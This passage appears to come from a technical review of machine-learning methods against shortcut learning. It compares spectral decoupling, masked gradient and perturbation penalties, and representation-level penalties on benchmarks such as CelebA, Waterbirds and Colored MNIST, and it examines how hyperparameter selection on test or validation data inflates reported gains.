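Much of spectral decoupling's gain on CelebA disappears when plain training is better tuned. Puli and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for every method. When they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, plain training reached 72.8%, 32 points more than in *Gradient Starvation*. Spectral decoupling reached 81.4%, so its advantage shrank from 43 points to about 9. Plain training's result is uncertain because its standard deviation was 9.4 points over only two runs.

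They then chose the settings without any shortcut labels, by average validation accuracy with the classes weighted equally.

| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 67.8% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

Just Train Twice trains one network, finds the examples it gets wrong and gives them more weight when training another. Correct-n-Contrast also trains a network normally first, then trains a second one to respond similarly to images that have the same label but seem to differ in the shortcut. Both methods usually rely on validation data with shortcut labels, and without those labels they sometimes did worse than plain training. Spectral decoupling without those labels lost 11 points on CelebA but only about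 2 on each of the other datasets. It took no longer than plain training, about 20 minutes per pass through CelebA, compared with 80 for Just Train Twice and 180 for Correct-n-Contrast.

Puli and colleagues' results are the best evidence that spectral decoupling helps with imperfect, unlabelled shortcuts, but they don't rule out class imbalance as a cause. Puli and colleagues used class-specific settings on all three datasets, and their selection rule favours a classifier that treats the classes evenly. Plain training had no comparable setting for moving the decision boundary towards the rare class.

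Their results also suggest why tuning helps plain training so much. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of plain training varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. The best network came from the 13th pass through the data in a run where both were large, and its loss was about 0.4 both on images that fit the shortcut and on images that do not. Puli and colleagues argue that large values make training unstable, which keeps the margins from growing and so acts like a penalty on logits. They cite Idrissi and colleagues (2022), who had found that such tuning brings plain training close to methods like Just Train Twice.

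### Tissue images with cut-out squares

Pohjonen and colleagues added a shortcut to microscope images of prostate tissue. Half of the 200,000 training images were cancerous, and they cut 16 small squares out of each image in a subset made up of 25% of the benign images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. A classifier that called images with squares benign and all others cancerous would be right on 61% of the training images. In the test set, every cancerous image had squares and no benign image did, so this classifier would always be wrong. For comparison, they trained networks on images that all had squares, which made the squares uninformative.

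| Training | Accuracy | Share of cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 75.2% | 52.3% |
| Spectral decoupling | 83.7% | 71.5% |
| Weight decay, squares on every image | 87.5% | 83.2% |

Spectral decoupling recovered more than two thirds of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. But the researchers used the variant with four settings and tuned it on the test set, so they present the result only as a demonstration.

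The chosen settings suggest another explanation. The target logit for benign images was 1.83, which is on the cancer side of zero. For cancerous images it was 2.61, with a far weaker penalty. By the same calculation as for CelebA, a flexible network would give benign images a logit of about −1.0 and cancerous images about 6.0. The midpoint is 2.5, above the decision threshold of zero, so the network would classify an image as cancerous even if it looked somewhat more like the benign ones. In this test set the shortcut can only make the network miss cancers, so a bias towards classifying images as cancerous improves accuracy even if the network relies on the squares as much as before.

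The other findings are consistent with this. The simple penalty did not help on these images, and it cannot move the boundary in this way. Maps of the image regions that most affected the predictions did not differ significantly between the two methods. If the accuracies weight both classes equally, as the paper indicates, accuracy on benign images fell from 98.1% to 95.9%.

### Blurred slides and another hospital

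The other experiments on tissue images used the simple penalty with λ = 0.01, so class-specific targets cannot explain their results. Pohjonen and colleagues blurred or sharpened the test images by increasing amounts, or weakened one of the two stains that make cells visible. They trained five networks with each method, using random alterations of the training images that included sharpening but not blurring.

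Spectral decoupling improved accuracy by 4.6 points under the strongest sharpening and by 12.4 points under heavy blur. The networks had been trained with sharpening but not with blur. For the pink stain, eosin, the gain grew from 1.2 points with a slight reduction to 8.5 points with complete removal. For the blue stain, haematoxylin, networks with and without spectral decoupling did equally badly.

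Pohjonen and colleagues also tested the networks on four sets of real images: two from held-out patients, each set scanned on a different machine; one from 60 later patients at the same Helsinki hospital; and one from a hospital in the Netherlands. Spectral decoupling outperformed weight decay by 0.35, 1.0, 3.6 and 9.5 points, ordered from the set most like the training data to the one least like it.

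Most of the 9.5-point gain on the Dutch images seems to come from robustness to differences in staining. When the researchers adjusted the colours of these images to match the training data, the networks trained with weight decay improved by 7.5 points, but still did slightly worse than networks trained with spectral decoupling did on the unadjusted images. Adjusting the colours also takes far more computation than the penalty, which adds almost none.

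These gains are useful, but nobody measured a shortcut in these data. Stain strength may have varied too little in training for the networks to handle other values. *Gradient Starvation* found a similar benefit in data with no deliberately added shortcut. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7% on CIFAR-10 photographs altered to fool the network, and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered photographs. A network can become less sensitive to small changes in an image and still rely on the background.

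### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

An experiment on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays more clearly separates resistance to a shortcut from general robustness. Pohjonen and colleagues first trained networks on 9,171 X-rays from BIMCV, a Spanish collection in which patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals. They then added 114,227 X-rays from PadChest, a collection from a single hospital in which every patient is negative. In the combined data, a network that recognised the hospital could correctly label 93% of the images without using any information from the lungs. The test images came from other sources in at least 51 countries.

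The paper measures performance by AUC, which depends only on how the network ranks the images. Moving the decision boundary does not change AUC, so the explanation suggested for the cut-out squares cannot apply here, even though this experiment also used class-specific settings.

Adding PadChest enlarged the training set more than tenfold but lowered the AUC by almost the same amount with both methods (0.065 and 0.067). Pohjonen and colleagues conclude that spectral decoupling did not prevent the networks from learning the shortcut, possibly because it was so easy to learn. They recommend removing obvious spurious correlations from the training data before relying on the penalty.

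It is less clear which method did better overall. The AUCs were 0.812 and 0.778 after training on BIMCV alone, and 0.747 and 0.711 after training on the combined data. The paper repeatedly states that spectral decoupling was significantly better, but where it reports these AUCs, it attributes the higher one in each pair to weight decay. Whichever is correct, AUC fell by a similar amount with both methods.

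### Shortcuts that change from task to task

Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, reports a benefit in what looks like the fully redundant case. The paper is about continual learning, in which a network trains on a sequence of tasks, each with its own data. The network had to separate CIFAR-10 images of means of transport, including horses, from images of other animals. Each training image had a 2-by-2-pixel square at a random position, coloured by class, and the test images had no square.

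After one task, ordinary networks were almost perfect on images with squares and close to chance on images without them. Over ten successive tasks, spectral decoupling clearly outperformed both training without old data and mixing old examples into the new ones. But accuracy varied widely during training, and the average for every method stayed below 70%, compared with 96.7% for a network trained on images without squares.

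Unlike in the usual fully redundant case, the colours here changed with every task, and spectral decoupling trained on stored images from earlier tasks as well as current ones. The colours that solved the latest task didn't help with the old images, while the vehicle or animal was informative in all of them. Each new task also made the old colour rule useless, which raised the loss, and the network could lower it by learning about the objects. In the collages of Teney and colleagues, by contrast, the same digits predicted the label throughout training. Lesort's test was also easier than theirs because it removed the shortcut.

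Lesort also varied the share of images with a square. When it was 75% or less, plain training did best, with or without stored examples, and spectral decoupling brought no advantage. At least a quarter of the images then had no square, which was apparently enough for plain training to learn the objects. Starting from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs, practically solved the problem. Dropout before the last layer did not help at any of the three rates tested.

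### Several shortcuts at once

The weakest result for an imperfect shortcut comes from Biased MNIST, which Shrestha and colleagues designed to contain seven shortcuts at once. Each image is a three-by-three grid with a digit in one cell. The shortcuts are the digit's position and colour, the background colour, the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells, and the type and colour of a texture. In training, each shortcut has the value associated with the correct digit in 70% of images. At test, all seven are random.

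Plain training reached 42.0% accuracy and spectral decoupling 41.3%, averaged over three runs; guessing would give 10%. Learning from Failure reached 56.6% with the same network. The training images therefore contained enough evidence for a network to rely more on the digit, but spectral decoupling did not help it do so.

The number of shortcuts may explain this. Each is much less reliable than the digit, but together they are almost as reliable. The convolutional network hardly used the position of the digit, which leaves six shortcuts. If these are independent given the digit, the value that most of them indicate is correct on about 97% of the training images. A network that combines them can give nearly every image a large positive margin without using the digit, so the data are close to fully redundant. Spectral decoupling limits the size of the margins but creates little pressure to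 use the digit instead of these shortcuts.

Shrestha and colleagues also tested the methods on GQA-OOD, a set of questions about photographs in which some answers are much more common than others. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy, averaged over common and rare answers, from 44.8% to 46.9%. No other method had a higher average across the different ways of defining the groups, but the 2-point gain comes from a single run and could easily be chance.

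The table below lists the gains over plain training or weight decay. They are not strictly comparable, because some are in overall accuracy and others in worst-group or group-averaged accuracy.

| Data | Shortcut | Gain (points) | Basis for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Dominant | 44.7 | Test data |
| CelebA, *Gradient Starvation* | Imperfect | 42.9 | Worst-group accuracy |
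| CelebA, Puli and colleagues | Imperfect | 12.8 | Class labels only |
| CelebA, Shrestha and colleagues | Imperfect | 8.3 | Group-balanced validation accuracy |
| Waterbirds | Imperfect | 9.6 | Class labels only |
| Toxic comments | Imperfect | 7.1 | Class labels only |
| Tissue with cut-out squares | Imperfect | 8.5 | Test data |
| Biased MNIST | Seven imperfect, almost redundant together | −0.7 | Group-balanced validation accuracy |
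| Collages | Fully redundant | −0.3 | Best network on test data |
| GQA-OOD | Several, not measured | 2.1 | Group-balanced validation accuracy |
| Prostate images from another hospital | Not measured | 9.5 | Ordinary validation data |

When the shortcut is imperfect, spectral decoupling more typically gains 7 to 13 points than the 43 first reported on CelebA. Even these smaller gains come mostly from the version with class-specific settings, and no comparison includes plain training with an equivalent correction for class imbalance.

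Two more recent comparisons omit spectral decoupling. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tests eight existing methods on five datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, and *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) names fifteen. Both papers include Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast, which spectral decoupling outperformed in Puli and colleagues' test without shortcut labels.

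## Gradient penalties aimed at a known shortcut

The L1 and L2 gradient penalties equally discourage a network from responding to a bird and to the water behind it. If someone can mark the water with a mask, training can penalise the gradient only there. The mask identifies the water as the shortcut, which cannot be determined from training data in which the bird and the water always indicate the same label.

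### Masking the input gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the masked penalty. Each training image comes with a mask A, in which Aᵢ is 1 for pixels that should be irrelevant and 0 for the rest. Training adds

λ Σᵢ Aᵢgᵢ²

to the cross-entropy, where g is the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all classes. An empty mask removes the penalty, and a mask over the whole image turns it back into an ordinary L2 gradient penalty.

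The mask makes a large difference in the two-input example where the shortcut is fully redundant and has five times the core feature's scale. With contributions a from the core feature and b from the shortcut, the squared error plus the masked penalty is

(1 − a − b)² + λb²/25.

For any λ above zero, this is lowest at a = 1 and b = 0. None of the unmasked penalties brought the shortcut's share below half in this example.

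Ross and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST, in which every handwritten digit has a 4×4-pixel grey square in a random corner. The square's brightness is 255 − 25y for digit y in training, but random at test. A network with two small hidden layers reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST. On Decoy MNIST it reached 99.6% in training but 55% at test. When the masks covered the squares, test accuracy returned to the level of ordinary MNIST.

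The method also worked on tabular data. Ross and colleagues joined records of two flower species to records of two tumour types, so that either half of a record predicted the label. A model trained without the gradient penalty reached 92% test accuracy, which fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they applied the penalty to those measurements during training, removing them at test made almost no difference.

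The penalty can work when only a small share of the images have masks. On tiny synthetic images, two rules each predicted the label perfectly, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without masks, the network always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made it switch to the top-row rule. Fifty masked images were enough if every training batch included some of them. With fewer masks or a weaker penalty, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

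If nobody can draw a mask, a trained network's gradients can provide one. Ross and colleagues marked the inputs with the largest gradients, trained a new network with a penalty on its gradients at those inputs, and repeated the process. On Decoy MNIST, one round restored normal accuracy. On the collages of Teney and colleagues, networks trained in sequence kept using other pixels of the same digit, so the success on Decoy MNIST may depend on how small and uniform the grey square is. Someone must still choose which of the resulting networks to use.

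### Flat at the training images, steep in between

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) objects that a small gradient at the training points does not keep the function flat elsewhere. Suppose a shortcut s is always −1 or +1 in training. The logit 5·tanh(5s) is then almost exactly −5 or +5, and its slope at s = ±1 is about 0.005, compared with 5 for the linear logit 5s. A penalty on the squared slope is therefore about a millionth as large, yet the shortcut alone still determines the prediction. Almost all of the change in the logit occurs between s = −1 and s = +1, where there are no training examples.

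Weight decay discourages such steep steps, but it also restricts how the network can respond to the core feature. Heo and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network and points in a plane, where the vertical coordinate was irrelevant. With the masked penalty alone, the decision boundary was vertical near each training point but curved overall, and adding strong weight decay straightened it.

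Their theoretical argument uses a Gaussian process, a way of fitting functions in which a length scale sets how quickly the function can vary. They fix the slope along the shortcut at zero at every training point, then move an input by δ in that direction. Their lower bound on the change in the output is proportional to δ and to the average inverse squared length scale, so keeping the change small requires a very smooth function. The theorem is too strong as stated, because all-zero labels would give a completely flat function, but the tanh example shows that the problem is real.

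### Changing the masked pixels

Heo and colleagues propose adversarial training restricted to the masked region. To the ordinary loss they add a multiple of

max over |εᵢ| ≤ κ of loss(x + A·ε),

where A·ε changes only the masked pixels and κ limits the change to each. They try three ways of approximating this maximum:

- Random noise replaces the worst change with an average over random ones.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a harmful change in seven steps.
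- Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a range for every unit in the network that is certain to contain its output. A unit with weights 2 and −1 on two pixels between 0 and 1, for example, has a range of −1 to 2. Training then uses the worst logits within the final ranges.

They also prove an upper bound on how much the output can change along the shortcut. The bound is proportional to the largest gap, measured along the shortcut, between any possible input and the nearest input with low loss. Training that covers the whole range of shortcut values closes this gap without requiring a smoother function.

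Random noise is weak against shortcuts that fill many pixels, because independent noise averages out over them. In a simple linear example, D masked inputs all equal the label, and one core input equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. With independent noise of variance 1 added to each masked input, the model gives the core input K/(K + D) of the total weight. For K = 100, this share is 99% with one masked input but only 20% with 392, half the pixels of an MNIST image. A masked L2 penalty of strength 1 would give the same shares, so it also needs to be stronger for larger shortcuts. The effect of the worst-case change depends on the sum of the absolute weights, so it does not average out over many pixels.

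Heo and colleagues compared these methods on three datasets with masks for every shortcut region. Their version of Decoy MNIST is harder than the original because a colour that reveals the digit fills half of each image. The plant photographs show healthy and diseased leaves, with the background as the shortcut. In the skin-lesion images, a coloured patch appears beside about half of the benign lesions and none of the cancerous ones.

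| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Decoy MNIST | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Masked gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| PGD | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| IBP | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

On Decoy MNIST, the combined methods did far better than either method alone. The median gradient over the decoy was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with IBP, but relative to the gradient over the digit, it was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with IBP. So the gradient penalty had flattened the network's response to both the digit and the decoy, while IBP had kept a strong response to the digit without fully removing the response to the decoy. The validation images for this dataset also had mismatched decoys, which helped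 in choosing the settings.

The gains on skin lesions are smaller and less certain. The masked gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without patches from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on cancerous ones from 79.6% to 63.2%. PGD with the gradient penalty reached 69.6% on the benign lesions and 70.4% on the cancerous ones. Shifting the decision boundary so that more lesions are classified as benign could produce much the same trade-off.

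Heo and colleagues tested reliance on the patches more directly by painting over them with the image's average colour. Accuracy on those benign lesions fell from 99.0% to 62.2% with PGD, from 98.5% to 81.6% with IBP, and from 99.6% to 82.5% with IBP and the gradient penalty. The results varied by 10 to 17 points between runs, and the test did not include plain training. Still, networks trained with each of the three methods evidently relied on the patches to some extent. One possible reason is that images without a patch have an empty mask, so nothing in training discourages the network from treating a missing patch as a sign of cancer.

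The masked gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as plain training on this dataset, IBP 2.2 times and PGD 4.9 times. The combinations took 3.5 and 7 times as long.

### Shortcuts that fill the whole image

A pixel mask is little use against a change in brightness, because it would have to cover everything, including the core feature. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, penalise the gradient in a network's internal representation instead. Let a be the list of activations in a late layer and h the direction in which they move when the shortcut is present. The penalty is

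λ(∇ₐf · h)²,

the squared slope of the output along that one direction. People only need to label some images as having the shortcut or not, without saying where it is. The layers below stay fixed during this training, because h would otherwise stop representing the shortcut.

Dreyer and colleagues calculate h as the covariance of each activation with the shortcut label. The more common choice is the weight vector of a linear classifier that detects the shortcut, but this can point in the wrong direction. If the shortcut adds 1 to the first of two activations and both contain the same random noise, the classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise. This gives h = (1, −1), although the shortcut moves the activations along (1, 0). A network that outputs the sum of the two activations then incurs no penalty, even though it responds fully to the shortcut. The covariance gives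 the correct direction. In experiments with inserted shortcuts, the covariance direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change the shortcut caused in the activations, compared with less than 0.6 for the classifiers.

Dreyer and colleagues fine-tuned networks on four datasets. They brightened X-rays of hands, hid a message in the least significant bits of skin-lesion images, and added a timestamp to ImageNet photographs, each in one class only. In CelebA, the shortcut was a shirt collar, which rarely appears with blond hair. The table gives the accuracy of VGG-16 on test images that contain the shortcut.

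| Accuracy (%) | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 49.8 | 34.9 | 43.5 | 82.8 |
| Masked input gradient | 49.8 | 42.8 | 49.6 | 91.2 |
| Gradient along h | 77.7 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 92.6 |

The pixel mask covered the whole image for brightness and the hidden message, so these columns directly compare unmasked and targeted gradient penalties. Across three network architectures, the unmasked penalty gained 0 to 5 points on the brightened X-rays and the targeted one gained 26 to 28. On the hidden message, the unmasked penalty gained 4 to 8 points and the targeted one gained 13 to 22. Accuracy on images without the shortcut usually changed little, but for one architecture it fell from 84.2% to 78.7% on skin lesions, probably because h overlapped with directions the network needed.

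The penalty can also apply to a single class. The photographs of tench, a kind of fish, carried a timestamp that is irrelevant to recognising the fish, but similar features help to recognise a digital clock. Penalising only the "tench" output preserved accuracy on classes like the clock, whereas methods that altered the activations for every class reduced it.

### Guessing the shortcut from its correlation with the label

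In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) train an autoencoder that describes each image by a list of numbers meant to vary independently. Instead of using shortcut labels, they assume that the numbers most correlated with the class label represent the shortcut. If number j has correlation vⱼ with the class label, training adds noise to it in proportion to vⱼ. A further term penalises the squared change this noise causes in the logits. For small noise, the result is an L2 gradient penalty that weights direction j by vⱼ², plus a curvature term.

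Weighting the penalty by vⱼ² can favour the core feature even when both features predict the label perfectly. Suppose the shortcut is one number and the core feature is spread evenly over n uncorrelated numbers, all with unit variance. The shortcut then has a correlation of 1 with the label, and each core number has a correlation of 1/√n. If the core feature contributes a to the logit and the shortcut contributes b, the unweighted penalty is a² + b², which divides the logit equally between them. The weighted penalty is a²/n + b², which gives the core feature n/(n + 1) of the logit, or 80% if n = 4. But if the shortcut is spread over n numbers and the core feature is a single number, the core feature gets just 1/(n + 1).

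Pal and colleagues varied how often colour matched the label in the Colored MNIST training set, and measured accuracy on data with the correlation reversed.

| Colour agrees in training | Plain training | Learning from Failure | Pal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.8% | 58.5% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 66.7% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 27.3% | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.3% |

Every row used the same settings. The method lowered performance by about 4 points when colour was uninformative, and it worked even when colour predicted the training labels perfectly and the digit did not. Equal noise in every direction did not help, nor did targeted noise when the autoencoder failed to separate colour from shape.

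When the training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 27.5% to 58.9% on CelebA, but only from 23.9% to 31.0% on Waterbirds. Pal and colleagues attribute the weak Waterbirds result to the difficulty of separating the bird from the background in small images. Information about the background may also have been spread over many numbers. With a pretrained ResNet-50 and the usual exceptions in the training data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% to 87.3%. Training used no shortcut labels, but model selection did, because it relied on worst-group validation accuracy. On tissue images from new hospitals, the gain was 1.6 points, less than the variation between runs.

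### The length of a spoken answer

Some shortcuts are easy to measure but do not correspond to any pixel or input value. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) studies programs that grade learners' spoken English. If such a program rewards length, a learner could exploit it by talking for longer. The program receives a transcript or a recording, not a word count, so a masked penalty has no derivative with respect to length to reduce.

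Gao and colleagues therefore do not penalise a gradient. They minimise

−ρ(predicted score, human score) + λρ(predicted score, length),

where ρ is the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two sets of values. A smooth approximation to the ranks makes this trainable. The method needs a formula for the shortcut and a level of correlation to aim for, which here comes from human examiners.

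| Correlation of length with | Word count (text grader) | Speaking time (audio grader) |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Scores from the grader without the penalty | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The text grader's correlation fell to the human level at λ ≈ 0.13, with little loss of agreement with the examiners. The audio grader needed λ ≈ 0.17 and lost somewhat more agreement. Correlation with the speech recogniser's confidence, which neither grader had relied on too heavily, stayed nearly the same until the penalty became much stronger.

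A grader's scores can correlate with length as closely as human scores do even if the grader still rewards padding. Better speakers tend to say more, so even a grader that ignored length would give scores that correlate with it. Testing whether padding still works would require padded versions of the same answers, but the experiments used only genuine ones. A penalty along a direction h for length, found from the covariance of activations with word count, would address the grader's response to length more directly, though only for small changes in the activations.

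### Incomplete and misplaced masks

The targeted penalties differ mainly in what someone must know before training.

| Penalty | Knowledge required |
|---|---|
| Unmasked L1 or L2 | None about the shortcut, but success depends on its scale |
| Masked input gradient | Which pixels or columns are irrelevant |
| Gradient along h | Which of a set of examples contain the shortcut |
| Gradient weighted by correlation | That the shortcut correlates with the label more strongly than each part of the core feature |
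| Rank correlation | A formula for the shortcut and an acceptable correlation |

The penalty protects against a known shortcut only to the extent that the mask covers it. Suppose the fully redundant shortcut, again with five times the core feature's scale, is spread evenly over many pixels, and the mask misses a tenth of them. The missed pixels have a squared length of 2.5, compared with 1 for the core feature, and the penalty affects neither. After gradient descent from zero weights, the missed pixels therefore supply 71% of the margin, and the classifier fails when the shortcut reverses. The core feature supplies most of the margin only if the mask covers more than 96% of the shortcut.

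A mask can also cover one shortcut completely and miss another that accompanies it. Heo and colleagues note that skin lesions with patches also appear at a smaller scale than the others, which makes them easier to classify even without the patch. Masking the patch does not stop the network from using scale.

Covering too much is less harmful in the linear example. If the mask includes the whole shortcut and half of the core feature, the model can still fit every label using the other half, without incurring any penalty. A mask that covers the core feature and misses the shortcut does the most damage, because it penalises only the feature the model should use.

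## Choosing the penalty strength

Each of these methods has at least one setting, such as λ for a penalty or p for input dropout. Researchers usually train networks with several values and keep the network with the best accuracy on validation data. If those data contain the shortcut, this procedure can favour the network that relies on the shortcut most.

### How ordinary validation data mislead

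Suppose someone trains two networks on data like Waterbirds, one with a weak penalty and one with a strong one, and gets these (invented) accuracies.

| | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird | 99% | 96% |
| Background conflicts with the bird | 60% | 85% |
| Ordinary validation set (95% matching) | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| Correlation-breaking test set (50% matching) | 79.5% | 90.5% |

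The weak penalty scores higher than the strong one on the validation set but 11 points lower on the test set. The strong penalty scores 3 points lower than the weak one on matching images and 25 points higher on conflicting ones. Matching images are 19 times as common as conflicting ones in the validation set, so the strong penalty would have to gain more than 57 points on conflicting images to score higher there.

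When a shortcut is dominant, the two rankings must disagree. On Colored MNIST, for example, a network that switches completely from using colour to using digit shape loses 10 points of validation accuracy but gains 65 points of test accuracy. When the features are fully redundant, the validation set has no images in which they conflict, so the second row of the table cannot be filled in.

### Strengths chosen on test data

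Several of the main studies avoided this problem by using the test data to choose their settings. *Gradient Starvation* did so for Colored MNIST. Teney and colleagues did so for every method on BAR and reported that they found no reliable way to tune the penalty strength without the test set. On PACS, they also used test accuracy to decide when to stop fine-tuning the ResNet-18 that supplied the features.

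Pohjonen and colleagues tuned the target-logit variant on the test images with cut-out squares. For their other experiments, they tuned on validation data, choosing from six values of λ and, where each class had its own settings, four values of γ. A full grid for two classes has (6 × 4)² = 576 combinations. The tissue networks trained without spectral decoupling used a single weight decay value of 0.0001.

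Choosing the penalty strength on the test set measures the gain a method could achieve with perfect selection. Teney and colleagues defend reporting this gain because it allows for any selection strategy someone might invent later. They also argue that other papers select on test data less openly, since methods that fail on the test set rarely get published.

However, perfect selection can hide harm from the penalty. If the candidate strengths include one close to zero, the chosen network will do about as well as one trained without the penalty, even if every larger strength hurts performance. The best of several noisy results also overestimates true performance on average. If the strength had no effect and results were normally distributed across runs, the best of six would average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9.

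On BAR, average accuracy varied by only 0.1 to 0.4 points between runs, so picking the best of 20 strengths would add less than a point by luck. Spectral decoupling gained 2.3 points, so most of its gain is probably real. However, someone without photographs of unusual settings to tune on might not find the strength that produces it.

### The DomainBed protocol

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, take a stricter view. They regard a method without a rule for choosing its settings as incomplete, because any such rule assumes something about how the test data relate to the training data. Their software, DomainBed, compares methods on data from several sources, or domains, and hides one domain at a time for testing. It offers three rules:

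- Training-domain validation uses held-back examples from the training domains, so it is ordinary validation.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without one of the training domains, measures accuracy on it, and repeats this for each of them. The settings with the best average are then used to train on all of them.
- Test-domain validation uses held-back examples from the hidden domain, but allows only one look per choice of settings, at the end of training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle and do not consider it a valid benchmark.

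They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and hidden domain, searching over the learning rate again each time. They then repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so their error bars include variation from the search. In total, they trained 58,000 networks. The table compares plain training with IRM and with CORAL, which encourages a network's features to have similar statistics in every domain.

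| Accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST, plain | Colored MNIST, IRM | Seven datasets, plain | Seven datasets, IRM | Seven datasets, CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 51.5 | 52.0 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 36.7 | 40.3 | 63.2 | 62.0 | 65.0 |
| Test-domain | 57.8 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 69.2 |

IRM's lead on Colored MNIST grows from 0.5 points under ordinary validation to 9.9 under test-domain validation, so most of its apparent advantage comes from using test-domain data for model selection.

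The Colored MNIST figures average over three hidden domains, so they are not comparable with the 68.4% reported for spectral decoupling on the reversed domain alone. When the reversed domain is hidden, a network that follows colour scores 10%. When either of the other domains is hidden, the training data includes the reversed domain, which makes colour unreliable, so a network that reads the digit can score 75%. The average over the three domains is then 53.3%, close to the 51.5% for plain training.

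The 36.7% under leave-one-domain-out validation is exactly the average of 10%, 50% and 50%, so this rule may have selected networks that had learned almost nothing. A network trained on one colour scheme does worse than chance on the reversed one, so a network that guesses scores higher there. Holding out a whole domain therefore doesn't guarantee a good choice when there are only two domains to choose from.

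Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested fourteen methods and concluded that none beat plain training by more than one point on average. Their results support this for two of the selection rules, but CORAL beats plain training by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. They found none of the improvements statistically significant. They also point out that many methods can match plain training simply because the hyperparameter search can pick a penalty close to zero.

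Spectral decoupling was not among the fourteen. *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (2023) gives results for it with DomainBed's default settings on Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) and Terra Incognita (photographs of wild animals from four locations).

| Average accuracy (%) | Plain training | IRM | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 60.6 | 58.0 | 62.9 |
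| Terra Incognita | 38.8 | 38.4 | 42.0 |

Spectral decoupling did better than plain training on all eight hidden domains, by 1.0 to 4.0 points. Using default settings removes the advantage a method gets from a larger search, but the defaults may suit one method better than another. The choice of network matters more than the penalty here. With training-domain validation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 60.0% on Office-Home with plain training of a ResNet-18 and 66.5% with a ResNet-50. Neither dataset has a measured shortcut.

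*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that even DomainBed can leak information about the test data through the range of settings it searches. The paper recommends testing each trained network on several domains.

### Selection with and without shortcut labels

A small validation set with shortcut labels is a compromise between ordinary validation data and the test set. It lets researchers choose the penalty strength with the best worst-group accuracy, but the precision of that accuracy estimate depends on the number of images in the worst group. If the true accuracy in that group is 75%, the standard error is 8.7 percentage points with 25 images, 4.3 with 100 and 2.2 with 400. A hundred images are enough to reject a strength that fails badly, but not to rank two strengths that differ by 2 points. If 5% of landbirds appear over water, finding 100 such images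 means checking about 2,000 pictures of landbirds.

Puli and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy and, separately, by class-weighted average accuracy, which doesn't require shortcut labels. The table shows spectral decoupling's lead over plain training in worst-group accuracy.

| Lead in points | CelebA | Waterbirds | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection with shortcut labels | 8.6 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
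| Selection with class labels only | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.1 |

The lead holds under the stricter rule on all three datasets. But the rule is less demanding than it looks on Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues placed each kind of bird equally often on land and water in the validation set. Selecting by average accuracy on that set therefore favours networks that rely less on the background, even without background labels.

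CelebA is a better test because its validation images have about the same correlation as its training images. Removing the shortcut labels there lowered the score by 11 points for spectral decoupling and 15 for plain training. Weighting the classes equally probably prevented a larger drop, because blond men make up only 0.85% of the images but about 2.8% of the class-weighted average.

### A larger learning rate as the rival

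A penalty is useful only if it improves on well-tuned training without one. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied how much the learning rate, the size of each training step, affects robustness to spurious correlations by itself. Most of their datasets have a shortcut with exceptions in 2.5% or 10% of the training images. They trained most networks to classify every training image correctly, then tested them on images where the shortcut was unrelated to the label.

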